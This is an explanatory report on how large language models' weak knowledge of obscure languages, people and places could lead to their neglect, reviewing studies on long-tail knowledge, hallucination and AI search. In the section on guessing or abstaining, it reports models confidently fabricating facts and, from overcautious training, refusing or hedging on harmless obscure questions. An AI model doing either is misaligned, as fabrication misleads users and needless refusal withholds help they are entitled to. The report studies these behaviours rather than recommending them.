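# How gaps in AI models' knowledge could lead to neglect of obscure subjects and people

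## How a gap in a model's knowledge could lead to neglect

Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. These collections contain a lot about some subjects, such as English grammar, the Second World War and the most famous papers in medicine, but very little about others. As a result, models tend to know little about a language with few speakers, a village, a chemist whose papers two people have cited, or a research field with a dozen specialists.

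Several researchers and essayists worry that the gap could widen by itself. More and more people look things up through AI assistants. If assistants serve obscure subjects badly, fewer people may read about those subjects, then fewer may write about them, and the next models would learn from a thinner record. Nobody has observed this whole process. The evidence on its separate steps varies widely in quality, and much of it concerns programming forums or consumer products, which are not obscure.

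Researchers call the mass of subjects that each appear rarely in text the long tail. The name comes from the shape of a graph that ranks subjects by how often they appear, with a few very common ones on the left and a long, low line of rarer ones stretching to the right. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the Google researchers Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) include in the long tail rare people and things, specialist expertise, languages with little digital text, and history and culture that left few traces online. They add that rarity depends on where one counts, so a fact that hardly appears on the general web may be basic knowledge to a contract lawyer.

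An assistant can answer from parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. It can also use retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually from a web search, to use in its answer. A model with almost no parametric knowledge of a subject may still answer well if the search finds a good page, so evidence about its answers from one source does not settle much about its answers from the other.

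### One question, followed round the loop

A linguistics student who has to describe Maricopa, a Native American language of Arizona, might ask an AI assistant how the language marks plurals. The exchange could lead to neglect of the language in five steps.

1. Little text gives weak model knowledge. Few web pages discuss Maricopa, so the model picked up little about it in training.
2. Weak knowledge gives wrong, thin or missing answers. The student gets a confident guess, or two vague sentences.
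3. People who rely on the answers visit the sources less. The student finishes the essay without opening a grammar or a dictionary site.
4. People write and research less about the subject. The volunteers behind the dictionary site see few visitors and stop adding to it, and the student picks a better-covered language for a thesis.
5. Later models train on that thinner record, which leads back to link 1.

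The last link holds even if no material about Maricopa disappears. If the rest of the web grows and the Maricopa part doesn't, the language makes up a smaller share of the training data.

There is some data on the first two links for this student. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions made from a database of grammatical facts that linguists have recorded about 2,660 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 70% of the English questions correctly and 25% of the Maricopa ones, the lowest score among the 100 languages with the fullest records. Random guessing would score about 23% on average across the whole test. Of the eight factors examined, the size of a language's Wikipedia best predicted whether the models did well or badly on it, although Arčon and colleagues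 caution that this association may not be causal. The gap between English and Maricopa is more useful than the absolute scores, which are a poor guide to current assistants because the models tested are old by now.

Models do no better with the little-known chemist. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers and scored the answers from 0 (every name right) to 1 (no name right). The error exceeded 0.98 in all three models for papers with at most two citations, and fell to between 0.17 and 0.36 for the most cited papers. Chemistry and materials science had the highest error rates of the eight fields. The test was harsher than ordinary use because the models could not search the web and the prompt gave them no way to say that they did not know. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to pick from four lists of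 authors, it did far better than chance even on the least cited papers, scoring 79% after a correction for guessing. So "weak knowledge" often means that a model can recognise a name it cannot produce. A retrieved page might be enough for the model to produce the name, and link 2 would then fail for reasons unrelated to the training data.

There is much less evidence for links 3 to 5 when the subjects are obscure. *Holes in the web*, an October 2025 Aeon essay by Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies responsible AI at Cornell University, describes the loop: with each round of training, popular ideas grow stronger "while long-tail or niche knowledge fades from view". Dennison does not measure this. The essay's best examples are also of knowledge passed on by word of mouth, such as how the Neeruganti community once managed the lakes of Bengaluru. That knowledge was missing from the web long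 before AI assistants existed, and Dennison accepts that AI is not the root cause of its loss.

The record in link 5 could get thinner in two ways. People may write less. *From Competition to Collaboration*, a 2026 paper on AI and online forums, calls this danger "data starvation", in which fewer human contributions weaken models, which discourages further contributors. Or people may keep writing as before while generic model-written text piles up around their work, which is the route Badhe and colleagues stress. Both works describe these as risks, and neither reports having measured the loop. There are also formal theories of this narrowing, known as knowledge collapse.

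### The gap was there before the assistants

Developers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. According to Aeon, about 7.5% of the world's population speaks Hindi, yet Hindi makes up 0.2% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Tamil has more than 86 million speakers and makes up 0.04%, while English makes up 44%. Other languages barely exist online, and a six-class scale that Arčon and colleagues use puts 2,191 languages in the bottom class and seven in the top one.

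The sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 article *The Matthew Effect in Science* describes how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable contributions. Merton named the effect after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. The term now covers the general tendency of well-known work and people to gain further attention because they are well known. Merton's evidence, which he calls presumptive, came largely from interviews with Nobel laureates, who had probably benefited from the effect. He also cites a finding that any one chemist reads only about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals.

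An assistant that names only famous chemists would be continuing an old pattern. Obscure work already had few readers in 1968, so to show that AI causes neglect, one has to show that such work does worse with assistants than it would have done without them.

### Three meanings of attention

Writers on this subject say that obscure topics will lose "attention", and they can mean three different things.

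Link 3 is about page visits, the simplest kind, meaning how many people open the dictionary site. Link 4 is about contributions, citations and research effort. Contributions are what people add to the record, such as an edit to an encyclopedia, an answer on a forum or a new page. Citations are scholars' references to earlier work on a subject, and research effort is the work they put into a subject when they choose it for a project.

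*Good Question!* (2026) cites research that found a sharp fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after the release of ChatGPT. It also cites research that found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities, where members have stronger social ties. Programmers on both sites had the same new tool, so whether they kept contributing seems to have depended partly on what else the site gave them. Neither result concerns an obscure subject like the Maricopa language. A Maricopa dictionary kept up by people who love the language may survive with hardly any visitors, or it may depend on one person who gives up.

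A paper can also gain readers without its author getting enough credit. Merton quotes a laureate who describes the dilemma of whether to sign a student's paper. Nobody may read it without the famous name, but the student gets too little credit if the name is there.

If AI assistants took a third of the visits from every website, famous or obscure, that would hurt websites but would not by itself widen the gap between Maricopa and English. For obscure subjects to be neglected more, their pages would have to lose a larger share of visits, or the same loss would have to do them more damage. The second seems plausible for small projects with few helpers, but it needs its own evidence.

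### How strong would the loop be?

Even if all five links hold, the loop might not matter much. Its strength depends on the loop gain, g, which is the size of the further gap that one full turn of the loop creates, as a fraction of the original gap. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured g for any obscure subject.

Say that Maricopa starts 100 pages short of what a model would need to answer well, and that g is 0.3. The first turn of the loop costs the language another 30 pages, the next turn 9, the next 2.7, and so on. If s is the initial gap, the total is

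s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s/(1 − g)

which comes to 100/0.7, or about 143 pages (1.43 s). With g at 0.8 the successive losses are 80, 64, 51 and so on, and the total climbs towards 500 pages (5 s). If g is exactly 1, every turn costs as much as the one before and the gap grows without limit. Above 1, each turn costs more than the last.

A loop can therefore be real and still weak. At 0.3, seventy per cent of the final gap exists before the loop's first turn, and the first three turns add nearly all the rest. At 0.8, the loop causes most of the final gap, but slowly, and after ten turns the gap is about 457 pages. Each turn also takes time, because people have to write less and then a developer has to train a new model on what they wrote.

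The gain of the whole loop, g, is the product of what its five links pass on. If each link passes on 80% of what reaches it, g is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.33. For g to reach 0.8, each link would have to pass on nearly 96%, which seems high for a step like "the student did not open the dictionary, so its editors wrote less". But a single link can also amplify what reaches it. If a subject's only editor quits over a small drop in visitors, link 4 passes on far more than it received, and subjects with one editor are the ones at issue here.

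Climate scientists use the same formula for feedbacks that are known to exist. *Target Atmospheric CO2* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2008) starts from the roughly 1.2 °C of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause if nothing else changed. Fast feedbacks such as water vapour and clouds have a combined gain of about 0.6, which raises the warming to 3 °C. The slower response of ice sheets and other surface changes adds a gain of 0.2, which raises it to 6 °C. The smaller feedback adds 3 °C and the larger one only 1.8 °C, because the smaller one acts on top of the larger. The same would hold here if people wrote less and model-written text also crowded out what they did write. The gains of the two loops would add together, so two modest loops could have a strong combined effect.

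Hansen and colleagues also note that some feedbacks stop when their supply runs out, as the ice feedback does once the ice has melted. The neglect of an obscure subject may have a similar limit. Books already scanned stay available to later models as long as the files stay online, and if almost nobody writes about a language, neglect can't reduce the number of new pages by much.

### The opposite possibility

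Assistants might instead make obscure material easier to find. An assistant searching on a student's behalf may link to a scanned Maricopa grammar that the student would never have found with a keyword search, and the student may then read it, cite it and write about it. Links 2 to 4 would then run the other way and g would be negative. At g = −0.3, the same formula gives s/1.3, so a gap of 100 pages would shrink to about 77.

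*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared several AI search tools with Google's ordinary results and found that most of the tools cite less popular sites. More than 40% of the links in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, were missing from the top 100 ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) likewise found that AI Overviews and Google's Gemini assistant rely less on many of the most popular sites. The size of the difference is less clear. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), sites outside the million most popular made up 23.3% of the references in AI Overviews and 21.2% of ordinary results.

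All three studies measure how popular websites are, not how obscure their subjects are. Their figures count a little-read blog about the newest iPhone as niche and a Wikipedia article on Maricopa as mainstream. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of obscurity. It put 216 comparison questions to AI search tools, half about popular brands and half about less mainstream ones. For the niche brands, the tools relied on a concentrated set of sources that they shared with one another. If that carries over from brands to languages, an assistant might well lead the student to a Maricopa page, and lead every other student to the same one. Even then, the page gains a reader only if somebody clicks through to it.

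## Why models know less about subjects that are rarely written about

Researchers have measured link 1 of the loop, in which little text leads to weak knowledge, better than the other four links. This link concerns parametric knowledge, so the tests below cover models that answer without searching the web.

### How training turns text into knowledge

Developers first train a model to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that really came next a little more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text reads "Dante was born in Florence", a model that gave "Florence" a probability of 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, and one that gave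 it 90% gets a penalty of 0.1. The model becomes able to state Dante's birthplace because many sentences have shifted its weights in the same direction.

A fact that occurs ten thousand times in the training text produces 5,000 times as many updates to the model's weights as a fact that occurs twice. Badhe and colleagues state the general rule that the expected update for a fact is proportional to its frequency. The final difference in knowledge is smaller than 5,000 to one, because the updates shrink once the model predicts a fact well. But the rare fact gets only two updates, while billions of unrelated sentences keep changing the same weights.

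Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested how well a language model retains new facts. They used 120 passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, so that the model could not have seen the facts before. They resumed training from public, partly trained versions of the open model OLMo and added the passages to the ordinary training text, either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Each exposure to a passage immediately raised the probability the model gave to its facts, but the gain then faded, quickly at first and more slowly later. The gain lasted better after ten paraphrases of a passage than after ten identical copies. This puts a subject at a disadvantage if its only description is one paragraph that many sites copy.

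Chang and colleagues infer a threshold from the speed of the loss. If a fact appears so rarely in training that the model loses the whole gain from one appearance before the next, the gains never add up, and longer training of the same kind will not teach it the fact. This is a hypothesis extrapolated from their curves. If it is right, it matters for link 5, because the threshold depends on spacing. When the rest of the training text doubles and the number of Maricopa pages stays the same, the model encounters those pages half as often.

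*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) likewise compared showing models a passage once with showing them ten paraphrased versions, and found that they learned less from the single showing. Models near the end of training even assigned a passage a lower probability after one showing than before it. But frequency doesn't fully determine what models learn. *LMEnt* (2025) followed individual facts through training and found that models forgot some that the training text mentions more than a thousand times and learned some that it mentions ten times or fewer.

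Facts also interfere with one another. A model represents more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Badhe and colleagues, relying on a 2025 theoretical paper by Liu, Liu and Gore, report that the overlap does the most damage to rare features. In the experiments of *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), pre-trained models that learned new facts partly forgot closely related older facts. A model that has read ten sentences about Maricopa and a thousand about a better-documented relative might blur the two.

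Rare names and languages are also harder for models because of how text is split into tokens. Developers choose the list of tokens so that common strings need few of them. A frequent English word is usually one token, while an unusual surname or an Amharic word is split into several. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. To write such a name, a model has to produce every token in the right order. If it gives each of six tokens a probability of 0.8, the whole name has a probability of about 0.26.

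Badhe and colleagues say that fragments also make learning harder, citing several papers, including one by Petrov and colleagues (2023) on how tokenisation treats languages unequally. They name Amharic and Sepedi as languages where tokenisation makes a shortage of text worse. It is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the tokens, because languages with awkward tokens usually have little text as well.

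### The founding measurements

Two papers from late 2022 put numbers on the pattern. Their models are obsolete, but the shape of the curves is still useful.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. They used software to tag the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text, and called a document relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of the questions right when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The count is rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, 33% contained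 the answer and another 27% contained something useful.

Questions about rarely covered subjects do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while models did worst on them. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that used to have many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because the first model had also done badly on those.

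Between ten documents and ten thousand, BLOOM's accuracy rose about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, accuracy would fall by about 1.5 points on a subject that lost 30% of its documents, and by about three points on one that lost half. So the loop should do little harm to a subject with hundreds of documents if it removes only a modest share of them. A subject with three pages can lose all of them, but a model probably answers badly about it already. These estimates use an average curve from an old model and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

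Gathering more web text would not have helped much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections that different teams had built in different ways, and questions with few relevant documents in one collection tended to have few in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models know less about less popular subjects. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation was, drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It measures each question's popularity by the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 35% on the whole test and 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions. Two smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000 questions.

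Even those scores overstate what the models know, because some answers are easy to guess. When asked for the colour of something, for example, models often gave the most common answer, red. Badhe and colleagues cite Mallen and colleagues' paper for a broader claim, that training rewards a model for predicting a likely generic continuation over a rare true one. Their example is a model that predicts that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant. This is a plausible reading of Mallen and colleagues' results, though they tested finished models and not the training itself.

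The two papers differ on how much larger models improve on obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models knew more about popular subjects but hardly more about unpopular ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM steadily improved on questions about rare facts as it grew, but so slowly that matching human performance would take more than a quintillion parameters (10^18), millions of times BLOOM's size. Their introduction gives a quadrillion (10^15), still thousands of times its size. Badhe and colleagues credit Kandpal's paper with the finding that scale mainly helps with common facts, but that finding is from Mallen's paper. Kandpal and colleagues call scale "highly beneficial" for learning rare facts.

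### How far the gap has closed

Students at the University of Science and Technology of China run an annual hacking contest called Hackergame, whose challenges have idiosyncratic Chinese titles. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) describes asking each new model about it. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. By April 2026, the leading models could name challenges from several different years.

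Li then built a test of 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and ran it on 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Six reference models of increasing strength defined the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest reference model that can answer it, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Strong models now answer nearly every question in the first two tiers correctly. In the sixth, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. In the seventh, the best models scored only 22 to 28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses.

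Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how much size helps because their makers publish their parameter counts. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 30 points in the fourth tier, about 8 in the sixth and about 2 in the seventh. The last figure is low partly because the seventh tier contains whatever the strongest reference model missed. Still, the results suggest how both 2022 papers could be right, since scale helps a great deal with moderately rare facts and, so far, very little with the rarest.

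Better training methods have not increased how much a model of a given size knows. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that knowledge scores at a given size rose by an estimated 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, but a fact like the year a club started can't be worked out from other facts, so a model has to use some of its capacity to store it.

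Li's questions about people are more relevant to this report. The model must give a named computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The table shows the average score of 140 models, many of them small, so the best models do better than this average.

| Citations of the researcher's work | Researchers | Average recognition (Li) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% |
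| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Citations and a related index together explain only about 35% of the variation in recognition between individual researchers. Those with a Wikipedia page or a very popular piece of software to their name had recognition rates of at least 86%, however few citations they had. After allowing for citations, researchers with common East Asian names had a recognition rate of 22.6%, compared with 44.6% for those with distinctive names. A distinctive name therefore seems to make a researcher easier to recognize even if it breaks into more tokens, presumably because everything written under it is about one person.

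Li suspects that models learn less from research papers than from the tutorials, blog posts and course notes around them, but did not measure those other texts. If Li is right, link 4 matters more than one would estimate from citation counts, because models could come to know less about a field once people stop explaining it to outsiders, even if researchers keep publishing papers on it.

Models do badly on small places for a similar reason. Among the kinds of fact that Li compared, the founding years of places were the hardest relative to the places' prominence. A town's name appears in every text about the town, but its founding year may appear in only one sentence of a history section. A model needs mentions of a particular fact to learn it, and even a well-known subject can have details that are rarely mentioned.

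Models may also need to recall more than one answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure matters on which documented accounts differ. Open-weight models with fewer than ten billion parameters gave all the accounts 5.5% of the time on average, and the best model with more than a trillion did so 52.4% of the time. The most common failure was to give only one account, and in two cases a model that reasoned at length presented a single account as the consensus. A model could therefore omit one version of a disputed village history without stating anything false.

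### Absent, or stored and out of reach?

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) devised a way to distinguish these cases without looking inside the model. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it supply the missing piece. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four plain questions, two in each direction (where a band first played, and which band first played there). They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four right.

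GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without time to reason before answering, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them. The difference between rare and popular facts lay mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rarest fifth of facts, those from the least-viewed pages, and 99.5% of the most popular fifth. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning before answering added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. This fits the finding by Zhong and colleagues that GPT-4o could pick out authors it could not name unprompted.

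This finding may not extend far into the long tail, because every fact in the test, even those from the least-viewed fifth of pages, comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text. Li's results for more obscure material point the other way, since reasoning helped most in the third and fourth tiers and made no difference in the seventh. If the models had stored the seventh-tier facts and merely failed to recall them, reasoning should have recovered some. Together, the two studies suggest that strong models have stored most moderately rare facts but struggle to recall them, while the rarest facts are mostly missing. The Maricopa plural could belong to either group.

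### The singleton rate and the minimum error

A model can work out facts that follow a pattern, such as the plural of an English noun it has never seen, but not arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that, for statistical reasons alone, a calibrated model must make false statements about arbitrary facts at some minimum rate. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

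The argument rests on a method from Alan Turing, which uses how many things have been seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. By Turing's estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the log.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to training text. They call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once among the N training examples, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

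err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how much the probabilities the model gives to statements differ from how often such statements occur in the training text.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays. Eighty million are about 200,000 well-known people, at about 400 statements each. The other 20 million are about 20 million little-known people, each of whom appears once, perhaps in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so if δ is close to zero, the model will be wrong in at least 18% of its birthday statements. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model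 need not have an error rate much higher than the singleton rate, which is 20% here.

These errors concern people who do not appear in the training text at all, for whom the model can do no better than pick one of 365 dates. The model may have memorised all 20 million obituary dates, and the singletons only indicate how common the missing people are. In this example 99% of the people are singletons but only 20% of the statements are, and the bound uses the 20% figure. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines the rate the same way, as once-seen statements divided by all statements.

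The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Birthdays come close to this. Much knowledge about obscure subjects does not, since a grammar has rules and a village resembles its neighbours.
- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to state each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where this fails.
- People ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic. Somebody who asks only about little-known people will meet far more errors than the average.
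- The model is well calibrated. This tends to hold after the first stage of training, which rewards accurate prediction. Later stages, which shape the model into an assistant, can break it.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the argument on simple simulated language models. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miao and Kearns could also break this link by making the model miscalibrated. In some cases, giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved the false statements. *Innovation* (2026) shows that the bound in the 2023 version becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless one adds a further assumption about how evenly probabilities spread over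 facts.

The 2025 formula has a plainer limit when applied to a small subject. With 10,000 training examples, the third term alone lowers the minimum error rate by 90 percentage points, and with 1,000 it lowers it by more than 200, so the minimum falls below zero. The theorem therefore explains why a model that has read about millions of little-known people must get many birthdays wrong, but it sets no minimum for questions about Maricopa alone.

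### Guessing or abstaining

Models could in principle avoid false answers by always replying "I don't know", but in practice they often guess. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title when asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation.

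Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the tests developers use to judge them. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark every answer simply right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which exceeds the zero points for abstaining only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so a random birthday guess loses almost a full point on average and abstaining is the better choice.

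Companies differ in how far they have moved towards having models decline to answer when unsure, so raw scores on rare facts reflect both what a model knows and how often it declines. In Li's test, Claude Opus scored 73.5% in version 4.6, 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8. Li attributes the decline mostly to more frequent refusals and treats the later scores as lower bounds. Badhe and colleagues describe the same tendency as a side effect of training models to be cautious, which can lead them to hedge on obscure but harmless questions. Wrong answers made up 37 to 47% of the replies to Li's questions about founding years but under 1% of those about capitals, since a model can offer any plausible four-digit number as a year.

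The two failures harm an obscure subject in different ways. Abstention mostly makes it less visible. A student who reads "I don't know" may open the dictionary site, which would help the subject, or may conclude that there is nothing to find. If an overly cautious model abstains when it could have answered correctly, the subject loses an accurate mention. None of these studies followed the people who received the answers, so how often each of these happens is unknown.

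A fabricated answer gives the student no reason to look further, and it can also end up in the next model's training data if someone copies the false birthday onto a web page. One false date would have little effect on what a model learns about Einstein's birthday, because thousands of pages give the correct one. But if a person's real birthday appears only in a single obituary, the false date would be half of what the next model reads about it.

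## What assistants answer and whom they name

In link 2 of the loop, weak knowledge leads to poor answers. Retrieval seems to help with this much more when a student asks how Maricopa marks plurals than when a student asks which languages would make a good thesis subject. In the second case, the student hasn't named Maricopa and will hear about it only if the assistant brings it up.

### When the user names the subject

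An assistant with retrieval turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine ranks pages for each. The system selects some of these pages, or passages from them, and the model summarizes them, usually with links. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this system for an experiment in *What and Whose Knowledge?* They took the top 20 Google results for a topic, split them into paragraphs and gave the model the paragraphs closest in meaning to the prompt, up to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Commercial systems are more elaborate, but they also leave out most of what the search found.

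If a good page about Maricopa ranks well in search results, the model can take the rule from it. Retrieval should also help with facts that a model has stored but can't recall, because the page states them.

Web search can fill gaps in a model's knowledge only if a search takes place. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four search-connected models 2,400 times to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in European cities. Every request asked for a web search, but 7.4% of all answers, and 22.8% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cited no source. Żatuchin had to repeat an earlier batch of 600 requests to that model because the interface could not search the web for it and gave no warning. An ordinary user would be even less likely to notice that no search had taken place.

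How often Google shows an AI Overview varies with the phrasing of the search and the user's country. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. In late 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Search*, Overviews appeared for 55 to 70% of a fixed set of English queries in most countries that had them, but for only 8.3% in Somalia and 7.4% in Iceland.

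A search can also fail to find anything useful. Many village histories are not online, and a search engine will usually return loosely related pages instead of an empty list. *The Rise of AI Search* recounts a test in which Perplexity and Arc, two AI search tools, confidently described a nonexistent theory, "Jevin's theory of social echoes", with graphs and references. That test dates from early 2024, and some later systems do better. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models for physicists comparable to fictional people. With web search switched on, the larger model correctly refused more often, but the smaller one did not.

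Sometimes a search misses a good page because it is in another language. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Chinese AI search platforms rarely cited the English-language sites it tracked, apart from technical ones such as GitHub. Modern models can translate, but only the pages that the search returns. If the best account of an Ethiopian town is in Amharic, an assistant asked about the town in English may never find it.

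Famous namesakes cause a different problem. A search for "Maricopa" alone is likely to lead to Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix and has more than four million inhabitants. This affects even capital cities. In Żatuchin's test, GPT-5.6 Sol replied to 140 of 600 requests by asking which Dublin, Warsaw or Amsterdam the user meant, and the analysis had to discard names that belonged to American cities of the same name. A clarifying question is a good response if the user answers it. A little-known poet who shares a name with a footballer is worse off, since the model may never learn that there are two people with that name.

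Finally, the summary may not match the pages it cites. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and had a model check each one against the cited pages. Human annotators audited 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, most often because none of them mentioned the point. Unsupported claims were about as common when the sources were credible as when they were not. The study covered trending topics, on which readers can easily find a second account. An error is harder to catch when the summary misreports the only page about a subject.

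### Which websites the answers rely on

If AI search sent everyone to a handful of large websites, small sites about obscure subjects would lose visitors even when the answers were right. The two largest audits of AI Overviews disagree about whether this is happening.

Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews spread their citations more widely than the ordinary results on the same page. The five most cited sites received 20.0% of the Overviews' citations, while the top five in the first-page results received 47.0% of the links. For the top hundred, the shares were 57.1% and 72.3%. More than half of the sites the Overviews cited appeared only once in 40 days, and 29.8% of the sites they cited were not on the first page. But the searches came from Google's list of trending queries, and half were about sports.

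*The Rise of AI Search* reports the opposite. In about 11,000 real queries, all in English and run as if from 243 countries, AI Overviews linked more to the 1,000 most visited websites and less to smaller ones than ordinary results did. But in the paper's supplement, as noted earlier, the share of references to sites outside the top million is slightly higher for AI Overviews. Both results could be correct, because the headline result averages over individual searches and the supplement's figures seem to pool all the sites, but the paper does not explain the difference.

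The two audits also measure different things. If an Overview replaces three Facebook links with links to three national newspapers, its citations become less concentrated but still all go to very popular sites. Neither audit provides much evidence about obscure subjects, because both used queries that many people had typed or that came from standard research collections.

The choice of company may affect how concentrated the sources are more than the shift to AI does. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one site receives them all. Baidu's AI answers in Chinese scored 0.895, and one site supplied 27.1% of the sources. Google's scored 0.500 in Chinese and 0.462 in English, and the top site supplied 6.6% and 5.5% of the sources,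 respectively. Google's two scores are close, so the language of the question explains little of Baidu's concentration. The system, or the part of the web it searches, probably explains more.

### Which people models recognise

Without a search, an answer about a named person depends on what the model picked up in training. In the test of computer scientists described earlier, citations explained only about a third of the variation in whether models recognised a researcher. Li and Shi (2026) followed this up in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* with 4,685 people and things in 54 groups. They gave each of 36 models the names with short descriptions, such as a role, an employer and a field, and asked what it knew. A model scored only if it stated a specific, correct fact that the description did not give away. Models scored 2% or less on invented people, so even a low score for a real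 person reflects some knowledge.

| Group | Average share of models that recognised a member (Li and Shi) |
|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 92% |
| Open-source software projects | 87% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Top scorers in the Putnam, a North American university mathematics contest | 34% |
| Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
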